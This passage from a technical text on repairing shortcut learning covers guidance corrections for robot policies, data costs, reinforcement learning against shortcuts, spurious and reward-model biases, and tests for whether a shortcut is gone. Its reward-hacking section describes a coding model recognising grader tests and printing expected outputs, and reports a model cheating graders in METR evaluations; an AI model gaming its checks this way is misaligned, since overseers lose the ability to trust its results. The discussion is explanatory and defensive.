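Fang and colleagues leave the policy's weights alone and correct each movement as the robot makes it. They compute the movement with the instruction and without it, and exaggerate the difference:

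*a* = *a*_without + ω(*a*_with − *a*_without).

Suppose the policy would move 10 cm left without the instruction and 4 cm left with it. With ω = 1.5, the robot moves 10 + 1.5 × (4 − 10) = 1 cm left. Exaggerating the instruction's effect in this way raised π0.5's success rate on the new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained model supplied the movement without the instruction. Zhang and colleagues point out that exaggerating the whole effect also strengthens the influence of the recalled location. They strengthened only the instruction's effect through the image and removed its direct effect, which raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% on a test with moved objects.

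A few new demonstrations compare well with these corrections. On a real robot, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene and zero, one or two demonstrations of the alternatives. The table totals the results for four alternative tasks, with ten trials each.

| Demonstrations of each alternative task | π0.5 | π0.5 with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
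| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations without the correction did about as well as one with it, and two demonstrations with the correction did best. But each task had only ten trials, and the results were uneven. On one task, successes without the correction fell from three to two when the second demonstration was added.

### What robot and expert time costs

Published work usually reports how many demonstrations or questions were collected, but seldom what they cost. DROID, a dataset that a large group of laboratories released in 2024, is one of the few that also report hours. It contains about 76,000 demonstrations and 350 hours of robot movement, which 50 people collected over 12 months. That averages about 17 seconds per demonstration but only seven recorded hours per person, so much of the work in such a project probably goes into moving the robot,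 arranging scenes and putting objects back.

The cost-per-counterexample formula for annotators also applies here, with robot time added to the price of each item. The comparison of methods uses invented prices and times. A robot and its operator cost $60 an hour, and each demonstration or trial takes a minute, including the reset. An expert paid $30 an hour takes five seconds to answer a question about a single state, and a graphics processor costs $3 an hour. The quantities come from the experiments, except that 50 episodes stands for "tens" and 20,000 answers for "tens of thousands".

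| Work | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two demonstrations of each of four alternative tasks (Fang and colleagues) | 8 demonstrations | $8 |
| Training the separate model for the correction (Fang and colleagues) | 1 hour on 8 processors | $24 |
| Letting candidate policies act in Hopper (de Haan and colleagues) | 50 episodes | $50 |
| Demonstrations for one visual cue (Gerigk and colleagues) | 200 demonstrations | $200 |
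| Testing four policies on that cue (Gerigk and colleagues) | 320 trials | $320 |
| DAgger in Hopper (de Haan and colleagues) | 20,000 answers | $833 |

The methods in the table solve different problems, so the one that takes the least effort can't always replace the others. Eight demonstrations were enough to help because π0.5 already knew how to grasp and place objects. In the Hopper simulation, a program acted as the expert, so its answers required no human work. A human expert would also find some of the questions hard, such as how far to turn a steering wheel based on a single image.

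Testing can take more effort than collecting the data. Gerigk and colleagues ran 80 trials for each trained policy, 20 for each combination of task and cue, and compared four policies per cue. A developer repairing one policy would need fewer trials but would have to repeat them after every round of retraining.

The table also leaves out the damage a flawed policy can do when DAgger lets it act. The driving policy produces its most useful frames while it is heading towards a pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues note that a developer may be unable to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a half-trained policy gets into. A safety driver who takes over early limits the danger but also yields fewer counterexamples. A simulator avoids the danger, but it has to reproduce the cue, because developers can't discover that the policy depends on the dashboard light if the simulator doesn't draw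 it.

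## Using reinforcement learning against a shortcut

DAgger needs an expert who can give the right action in every state the policy reaches. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each rollout, which is an answer or series of actions that the model produces. A developer can therefore use it when nobody has written a good answer but a program or a person can check one. Whether reinforcement learning repairs a shortcut depends on how much reward the shortcut earns and on what else the model sometimes tries.

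### What the policy gradient requires

Suppose the clinic's model writes a short report before each diagnosis. It judges the lungs with probability *p* and otherwise follows the stamp. Training adjusts a number *z*, which the function σ converts into the probability *p* = σ(*z*). Let *R*_lungs and *R*_stamp be the average rewards of these two strategies on the training tasks.

A policy-gradient method takes the model's own rollouts, multiplies each one's reward by the change that would make that rollout more likely, and averages the results. Raising *z* increases log *p* at the rate 1 − *p* and decreases log(1 − *p*) at the rate *p*. The average follows in three steps:

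1. Rollouts that judge the lungs occur with probability *p* and contribute *p*(1 − *p*)*R*_lungs.
2. Rollouts that follow the stamp occur with probability 1 − *p* and contribute −*p*(1 − *p*)*R*_stamp.
3. The sum is *p*(1 − *p*)(*R*_lungs − *R*_stamp).

Reinforcement learning weakens a shortcut only if the shortcut receives less reward than an alternative behavior on the training tasks and the model sometimes produces that alternative.

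Reinforcement learning needs counterexamples as much as supervised fine-tuning does. If judging the lungs gives the right diagnosis 85% of the time and the stamp agrees with the diagnosis on 90% of the films, following the stamp earns more reward, so reinforcement learning strengthens the shortcut. On balanced data, following the stamp earns an average reward of only 0.5, so training favours judging the lungs.

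Reinforcement learning also starts more slowly than training on demonstrations. On balanced data with *p* = 0.01, its gradient with respect to *z* is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.35, or about 0.0035. A written demonstration of the lung strategy gives a gradient of 1 − *p* = 0.99, nearly 300 times as large. If the clinic has good demonstrations, it should probably use them first.

### Sampling eight answers

Many recent experiments on language models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares their scores. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, sampled eight per question and give the weight of answer *i* as

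*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

When one answer of eight is right, it gets a weight of about 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. When all eight score the same, every numerator is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. (Some versions add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which still applies.)

Suppose that on a counterexample the alternative always scores 1 and the shortcut always scores 0. The alternative appears at least once in a group of eight answers with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. The model learns from the group unless all eight answers follow the same strategy.

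| Probability of the alternative | Groups that contain it | Groups with mixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 0.9 | almost 100% | 57% |

At *p* = 0.01, the clinic would need to sample 69 answers for an even chance of seeing the alternative at least once. Films on which the stamp gives the right diagnosis don't help, because the shortcut also scores 1 on them. If only 10% of the films are counterexamples, fewer than 1% of all groups contain evidence against the shortcut.

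This problem has stopped real training runs. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tried reinforcement learning on a Llama model without supervised fine-tuning. Every run failed because the model wrote long, unstructured answers that the grader couldn't score. A developer can check for this problem before training by sampling answers to counterexamples. If none of 100 independent answers is right, *p* is probably below 3%, and the model needs some demonstrations before reinforcement learning can help much.

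### Following rules that changed after training

Chu and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes better than imitation. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on an 11-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. They then continued training from that checkpoint with either reinforcement learning or more SFT, using equal amounts of computation.

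One task was a card game in which the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was finding a route through city streets. The model trained with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the current rule each time. Chu and colleagues also changed the colour of the cards and moved the routes from New York to other cities.

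| Change in the test | Starting checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Directions, streets as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Directions, streets as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

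The figures for changed directions count correct individual steps, not completed routes.

More imitation made the model worse under every change, whereas reinforcement learning improved it. But the results for changed rules don't show that reinforcement learning removed a shortcut. Face cards counted as 10 throughout training, so a model that always assumed 10 earned as much reward as one that read the rule, and the policy gradient didn't favor reading it. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning improved the model's skill without making it depend on the fixed rule, while imitation created that dependence.

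Chu and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from a checkpoint that had received too much supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance under the new rule, and the model kept applying the old one. We would expect this from the gradient when the training tasks never contradict the shortcut.

### Whether better demonstrations close the gap

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue that the demonstrations were at fault. They trained models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. All the Sokoban demonstrations used the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the prompt renamed the moves, for example to A, B, C and D, the fine-tuned models' success rate fell to zero.

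To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a version of the game whose prompt gave the new names for the moves but whose program accepted only the old ones. A model could succeed only by ignoring the instructions. The fine-tuned Qwen model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still play but no longer used the names in the prompt.

They then gave the moves random names in each training example and stated those names in the prompt. Like balanced data, this stops any fixed word from predicting the right move. They also tried demonstrations with written reasoning. The table gives success rates for the Qwen model.

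| Training | Original names | Letters as names | Larger puzzle, two boxes | Fake version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed names | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| Answers only, random names | 91% | 92% | 9% | 0% |
| Reasoning, random names | 100% | 97% | 40% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 76% | 10% | 0% |

Random names removed the shortcut without any reinforcement learning, but didn't help with harder puzzles. Adding reasoning helped with both. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less reliable, because a Llama model trained the same way solved only 43% of the original puzzles, which suggests that its training had not worked well. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves.

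Hou and colleagues found that data had a similar effect on broader reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on 12 other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning used eight times as many solutions. When supervised fine-tuning used the same number, about 138,000, it did about as well. It did better still when 10% of the solutions came from a stronger model. About 98,000 of the 138,000 solutions had wrong final answers, but including them helped, possibly because some of their intermediate steps were right.

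Both replies weaken the claim that imitation can't generalize, but both still involve reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from a model they had already trained with reinforcement learning, and most of the solutions in Hou and colleagues' best mixture also came from such a model. Reinforcement learning may therefore be useful for finding good demonstrations, even if another model then learns from them by imitation.

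Two other papers give reasons to doubt that the contrast holds generally. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and that other comparisons used short training runs. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helps weak models but can harm strong ones. It also reports that some methods seemed to beat this usual sequence only because of software bugs.

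### Recovery from corrupted fine-tuning

A more direct test of repair is to damage a model on purpose. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small language model, on worked solutions to school maths problems. They inserted six kinds of error into the solutions, such as a wrong operation or a missing step, and carried each error through the remaining steps. They varied the kind and position of the error, whether the reasoning or the final answer was wrong, and the share of corrupted solutions. These variations and one clean dataset gave 361 configurations. They then ran GRPO on each model, with rewards based on the correct answers.

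They measured pass@2, the share of problems for which at least one of two sampled answers is right.

| Starting point | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| All solutions corrupted (average) | 13.80% | about 60% |
| No supervised fine-tuning | not given | 35.00% |
| Eight three-line examples with wrong sums | not given | 69.30% |

Before GRPO, the worst configuration solved almost nothing and scored 43.57 points below the model trained on clean solutions. After GRPO, no configuration was more than 1.83 points below that model. Training could still succeed because each model produced about 320,000 rollouts. At a success rate of 0.02%, that many rollouts would contain about 64 right answers even if the model never improved. A low success rate can therefore delay learning without preventing it, if the developer can generate enough samples.

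The sums in the eight examples were wrong, so the examples taught the model only how to lay out an answer. Even so, GRPO reached roughly twice the accuracy with them as without them. Misra and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the form of an answer, while reinforcement learning teaches it the reasoning.

The damage in this experiment came from supervised fine-tuning, not from pretraining. The pretrained model had solved 22.0% of the problems with a single answer, and a few passes over bad solutions probably left most of that ability in place. A model that learned a shortcut throughout pretraining may have no such ability. The experiment also used one small model, one dataset, and a grader that had the correct answer to every problem.

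### Robot policies

The street-navigation task is a step towards robotics because the model has to act on what it sees, but the model chooses among words for directions and doesn't control motors. Both problems are harder for the vision-language-action models described earlier.

If training only asks for a scene's usual task, a robot policy that does that task whatever the instruction says will earn full reward. To make the reward favour policies that read the instruction, a developer has to ask for different tasks in the same scene.

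The policy must then sometimes succeed at those tasks. In Fang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 succeeded in 13.2% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 0.4%. If every new task were equally hard, 68% of π0.5's groups of eight attempts would include both successes and failures, but only 3% of OpenVLA-OFT's would. In Gerigk and colleagues' experiment, ordinary π0 never succeeded after the camera positions were swapped, so there would have been no successes to reinforce. It would first have needed a few demonstrations or a reward for approaching the right object.

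### Reweighting what pretraining supplied

If reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the pretrained model already produces, that model should limit what the training can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts.

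They compared pretrained or instruction-tuned models with versions that had also received reinforcement learning, on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The reinforcement-learning versions did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter pretrained model was about 9 points ahead of its reinforcement-learning version after 128 attempts.

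An invented case with two problems shows how this can happen:

| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training made the model much more reliable on problem A but lost the rare solution to problem B.

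With so many attempts, lucky guesses could inflate scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On one easy benchmark, the pretrained model solved 25 problems that it usually got wrong, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. The pretrained model could also have produced the solutions that the models gave after reinforcement learning, but training on a stronger model's solutions did add new ways of reasoning.

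Other work supports parts of this account. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made a model's most successful reasoning patterns more frequent and its less successful ones rarer. Misra and colleagues found that the benefit of their short examples shrank from 39 points with one attempt to less than 10 with 32. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, in contrast, that a curriculum (a planned sequence of tasks) can extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with. This could work if each stage made the next stage's solutions likely enough to appear.

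Reweighting is sometimes enough to repair a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues repaired a Waterbirds network that already recognised the birds but gave the background too much weight. Reinforcement learning could similarly correct a language model that already uses the core feature but gives a shortcut too much weight. It is a poor choice when the model never uses the core feature, and it may make a later repair harder by eliminating rare strategies. Yue and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so longer training on stronger models may have different limits.

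### Gains from random rewards

A higher score after reinforcement learning doesn't show that the reward taught the model anything. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with several rewards, including one that ignored the answer and gave 1 or 0 at random. Accuracy on a standard maths test rose from 49.4% by the following amounts:

| Reward for | Gain in points |
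|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

When the reward was always 0, the model didn't change, as the formula for GRPO predicts.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to a habit from pretraining. The model often reasoned by writing Python code that it couldn't run. It was right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. With random rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%.

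More frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain from random rewards. With 65% of answers in code, the two accuracies give 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%, which matches the starting score. With every answer in code, the score would be 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The remaining 10 points must come from higher accuracy within one or both styles.

The 2026 revision of the paper explains why random rewards change the model in a consistent direction. GRPO clips the change in each word's probability, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. If a word has a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 0.72 restricts it. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, but for such words clipping restrains only the downward pushes, so words that were already likely become more likely. *Exploration vs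 Exploitation* (2025) gives a somewhat different account, in which clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

Replications agree that the effect depends on the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards helped the same Qwen model but did little for a Llama model or harmed it. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle. Llama almost never wrote code for these puzzles, so writing code can't be the only habit involved. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the Qwen model gained little on one maths test and got worse on another when its training prompts came from ordinary conversations instead of maths problems.

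The habit that training strengthens may itself be a shortcut. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results to test problems that had leaked into the pretraining data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards activate memorised answers. However, the latter counts any problem that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which could include real improvements. A result from Shao and colleagues separately supports the leakage explanation. On competition problems from 2025, written after the model's training data ended, rewards not based on the correct answer changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. On the 2024 problems, random rewards had raised accuracy by 10.2 points.

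A developer who uses reinforcement learning to repair a shortcut should repeat the run with random rewards, a control that *Spurious Rewards* recommends. If both runs raise accuracy on counterexamples by the same amount, the gain doesn't come from penalizing the shortcut.

### Shortcuts in reward models

For many tasks, a program can't check the answer, so developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer and use its predictions as the reward. The reward model can also learn shortcuts. For example, if annotators usually prefer longer responses, it may reward length.

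Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.3 points for each extra paragraph. A wrong answer with four extra paragraphs gets 1.2 points, more than the 1 point for a short correct answer. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthens the shortcut of writing longer answers, even if the model didn't tend to write them before.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, explain why more preference data of the same kind doesn't fix a length shortcut. Length can predict the preferred response directly. If more accurate responses also tend to be longer, a model can attribute some of the effect of accuracy, a core feature, to length. Both patterns are in the distribution the data come from, so collecting more comparisons doesn't remove them.

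Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the spurious feature. To make one, they take a preferred response and change the feature, for instance by removing its emojis. They then label either version as better with equal probability. If *m* is the model's preference for one version over the other, the average loss on the tie is

−½[log σ(*m*) + log σ(−*m*)].

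This loss is lowest when *m* = 0, so training pushes the model towards indifference. The strength of the push is proportional to tanh(*m*/2) and to the size of the difference between the responses. A tie with *m* = 2 pushes about 7.6 times as hard as a similar tie with *m* = 0.2, and a tie with *m* = 0 has no effect. Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on the original comparisons, measure *m* for every candidate tie, and keep those with the largest positive or negative values.

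They tested this by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then reversing the correlation between the spurious features and the preferred response. In one task, the model chose between hotels, and features such as the building's age were spurious. In the other, it chose the safer of two responses, and the number of emojis was spurious.

| 500 added ties | Hotels | Safe responses |
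|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Chosen by the size of *m* | 92.1% | 68.4% |

For hotels, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones.

To use this method, someone has to know what the spurious feature is and be able to change it without changing the quality of the response. Emojis are easy to remove, but shortening a response may also remove useful information. The experiments also used DPO, which has no separate reward model. Ties should help a reward model for the same reason they help DPO, but Moya and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning against one.

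### Reward hacking

A program that checks answers can have faults too. The Tetris algorithm that learned to pause the game exploited a reward that didn't measure what its designers wanted. This is called reward hacking. A coding model could hack its reward by writing a program that recognises the grader's test cases and prints the expected results.

Helping a model find its first successes can create this problem. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that rewards for intermediate progress can make learning possible where a reward for the final answer alone fails. In the card game, Lin and colleagues gave 5 points for a correct formula and 1 point for a formula that used the right numbers but missed the target. A formula with a wrong number lost 2 points. If an attempt to reach the target succeeds 20% of the time and otherwise uses a wrong number, it earns an average of 0.2 × 5 − 0.8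 × 2 = −0.6 points. Adding up the four cards earns about 1 point every time. Partial credit would then train the model to add up the cards instead of trying to reach the target, so a developer should calculate what the easiest answer that gets partial credit earns before starting a run.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of tasks (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, METR found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how cheating was scored. For example, suppose a model solves 40% of two-hour tasks honestly and gets past the grader by cheating on another 20%. Its time horizon is longer than two hours if cheating counts as success, because it then passes 60% of the tasks, but shorter than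 two hours if cheating counts as failure, because it then passes only 40%.

METR's finding doesn't show where the cheating came from. Reinforcement learning with graders that accept cheating could produce it in a model that had no such tendency after pretraining.

### The cost of tasks, graders and rollouts

The developer pays for three things: tasks on which the shortcut fails, a grader that detects the failure, and enough rollouts for the alternative to appear. If a group has *G* rollouts at a price of *c* each, then

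cost per useful group = *Gc* / (*fm*),

where *f* is the share of tasks that are counterexamples and *m* is the share of groups on those tasks that have mixed scores. With eight rollouts at an invented price of $0.001 each, the costs are:

| Share of counterexamples | Alternative has probability 0.01 | Alternative has probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5.18 | $0.48 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.02 |

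Balancing the tasks and giving the model a few demonstrations each save far more than a modest discount on computing. Misra and colleagues estimate that a GRPO run took 2.85 hours on one GPU, which costs $8.55 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. Fine-tuning on the shortest example sets took as little as 0.002 hours, which costs less than a cent.

Rollouts on a real robot are much more expensive. At the earlier figures of $60 an hour and one minute per attempt, a group of eight attempts costs $8. A useful group would cost about $12 for π0.5 on the new tasks and about $250 for OpenVLA-OFT, compared with $2 for two demonstrations. A simulator avoids most of this expense if it reproduces the cue.

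For small language models, tasks and graders usually cost more than rollouts. Suppose an engineer spends 60 hours at $100 an hour building and testing a grader, and annotators write 1,000 tasks at $2 each, for a total of $8,000. Ten passes over the tasks, with eight rollouts per task in each pass, produce 80,000 rollouts, which add $80 at $0.001 each. If each rollout is instead a long session of software tool use that costs $1, the rollouts add $80,000.

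The budget should also pay for people to read some of the highest-scoring rollouts, because a developer can't rely on a grader to detect its own faults. If 1% of those rollouts exploit the grader, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At $0.50 each, reading them costs $150. The developer has to repeat the check as training continues, since an exploit that is too rare to find early on becomes more common if it gets a higher reward than doing the task properly.

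## Checking whether the shortcut is gone or only suppressed

After any of these repairs, the developer has to find out whether the shortcut is gone or only suppressed. Five checks help to tell the difference, roughly in order of effort:

1. Change the cue in the input and count how many outputs change.
2. Test the model in a setting that supplied none of its training data.
3. Test for shortcuts other than the one being repaired.
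4. Probe the model's internal activity for the cue.
5. Briefly retrain a copy on data where the cue predicts the answer again, and compare how fast it relearns the shortcut with a model that never had it.

### Changing the cue

As in the attribution test, the clinic runs the model on each test film with and without the stamp and counts the pairs that get different diagnoses. Editing a film can change the diagnosis for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, so the clinic also has to check whether the diagnoses change in the direction the shortcut would cause.

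Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, ran this check on ImageNet models. Many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set do. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every validation image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Most of the new errors probably had a cause other than the shortcut, such as the watermark hiding part of the object, because the average probability that the model gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points. Accuracy on the cartons themselves rose by 40 points, which is stronger evidence of the shortcut because covering part of a picture shouldn't make it easier to recognise.

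CLIP models showed a smaller effect without any fine-tuning on ImageNet. The watermark raised their accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to pretrain some versions of CLIP, so this shortcut probably came from pretraining.

Removing a cue can also introduce a new one. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied an attention head that responded to text in the corner of X-rays. When they covered the text with a flat grey square, the head paid even more attention to the corner, because the square stood out too. Filling the area with realistic tissue avoided the problem. The clinic could similarly add a meaningless mark the same size as the stamp and subtract the changes it causes.

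### How many tests are enough

If a model fails on a fraction *f* of inputs, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives the highest failure rate compatible with no failures at 95% confidence. This rate is approximately 3/*n*. For 300 tests, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
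|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%. The bound applies to each group separately. If the clinic has only 20 stamped films of healthy patients and the model gets them all right, its failure rate on such films could still be as high as 14%, however many other films the clinic tests.

The tests also have to be independent. Ten slightly different crops of each of 30 films don't count as 300 tests. If the clinic has already used the films to choose between versions of the model, a clean result on them is too optimistic. And the bound covers only films like the ones tested, so a clean result with one hospital's stamp is weak evidence about a different stamp.

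### Testing in a new setting

The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that models' specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear, fell by up to 24% at outside institutions. In most of the outside tests, the models still detected more than 85% of cases.

Corrections for shortcuts may not carry over to other hospitals either, so a developer who has closed a gap between groups at one hospital can't assume that it will stay closed at the next. Yang and colleagues tested their Boston-trained models on a combined set from five other collections, gathered in California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. For fluid around the lungs, the gap between age groups in Boston predicted the gap elsewhere almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). For collapsed lungs, models with smaller gaps between white men and Black women in Boston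 tended to have larger gaps elsewhere (a correlation of −0.50). The relationship was negative or weak in half of the combinations they tested.

A failure in a new setting doesn't prove that the old shortcut survived, though. Yang and colleagues tested a model that identified X-rays without disease, first at Stanford and then in Boston. At Stanford, it wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error became 3.9 percentage points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men. Differences in scanners, patients or disease rates could have caused this even if the model didn't use sex as a cue. To find out whether a particular cue is responsible, the developer has to repeat the cue test on the new hospital's X-rays.

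### Testing for other shortcuts

Repairing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to measure this. Each image shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training data, the background and the object each match the kind of car 95% of the time. For example, most trucks appear on a country background beside a country object such as a cow.

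The table shows accuracy on unusual images minus accuracy on images distributed like the training data, in percentage points. Balancing here means discarding images until the groups are equal in size.

| Training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Balanced by background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced by object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
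| Balanced by both | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last layer retrained, background only | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |

Balancing by background eliminated the background shortcut but more than tripled the drop in accuracy caused by an unusual object. The linear model used earlier for edited reviews shows why this can happen. With one core feature and two equally useful cues, the best weight for each of the three is 1/4. If balancing makes one cue uninformative, its weight falls to 0, but the weights of the core feature and the other cue rise to 1/3. In UrbanCars, balancing by background also discards about 90% of the images, which may have made the problem worse.

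A tester who knows only about the background could mistake this for a successful repair. If they compared accuracy on usual and unusual backgrounds, using images that otherwise resemble the training data, they would see the lower of the two accuracies rise from about 80% to about 92%, based on the published figures. But accuracy on cars with a usual background and an unusual object falls from 86% to 56%. Those cars are only about 5% of the images, so their errors hardly affect the average.

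Balancing by both cues avoided the trade-off, but it left only about 1% of the training images, and overall accuracy fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. Li and colleagues got better results by altering the images instead. Their method trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration and a classifier that determines how much weight each layer gets. Its overall accuracy was 96.7%, and it lost only 5.9 points when both cues were unusual. The method still requires a developer to list the shortcuts in advance.

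The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Training against the texture shortcut increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, but the validation set has only 50 carton images, so the difference is three images. Many of the other increases were below 10% of the original effect.

Language models can have the same kind of hidden failure. Abouzahra (2026, *Learning When to Withdraw*) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to manage prepared actions, such as purchase orders, in a simulation. The model had to suspend an action when the evidence or permission behind it failed, and leave the others alone. Under one prompt, the fine-tuned versions decided correctly 77% to 92% of the time, compared with 45% to 63% for models without this training.

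One version nevertheless suspended 26 of 34 actions that still had another source of support and that it should have left alone. It may have learned to suspend any action connected to a failed piece of evidence. Versions trained on more varied examples, including some with backup support, made this mistake at most once. Abouzahra trained each version only once and changed several things about the examples together, so it's unclear which change helped. Average accuracy would not have revealed the mistake, so a developer should score the model separately on each rule it has to follow.

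### Probing for the cue

A probe tests whether a model encodes the stamp, not whether the model relies on it. A model that never had the shortcut may encode the stamp too, so the probe's result on the repaired model needs to be compared with its result on such a model. If the probe reads the stamp equally well from both, it has found no trace specific to the old shortcut. If it does better on the repaired model, some trace may remain, though it could be harmless. A linear probe that does no better than chance rules out only information that a linear formula can read.

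The study by Muhumuza and Kalenzi illustrates how easy it is to overinterpret internal measurements. They showed 200 chest X-rays to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs. This type of network splits an image into patches and uses attention heads to move information between them. One of the model's 144 heads often concentrated on text in the top-left corner. They counted an image as affected if the head's average attention to that corner was more than twice its average attention to the centre.

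| Model | Affected images |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 61.5% |
| Last two layers fine-tuned | 61.0% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 62.5% |

Replacing the text with realistic tissue raised the head's attention to the lungs by an average of 52% in the affected images and left it almost unchanged in the others. This is good evidence that the head responds to the text. The experiments don't support either of Muhumuza and Kalenzi's further conclusions, that fine-tuning preserves the shortcut and may entrench it, and that tests of a model's outputs can't detect it.

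The head behaved this way before the model had learned to diagnose anything from X-rays, so it can't have started as a rule linking text to disease. The researchers call it a detector of contrast in corners. They showed that the model encodes the text, but not that it relies on it.

Partial fine-tuning updated only layers that come after the head, so it couldn't have changed the head's attention. The difference of one image must come from something else, such as variation in the measurement. The rise after full fine-tuning was only two images. Meanwhile, the average ratio of corner to centre attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2, whereas entrenchment would have raised it.

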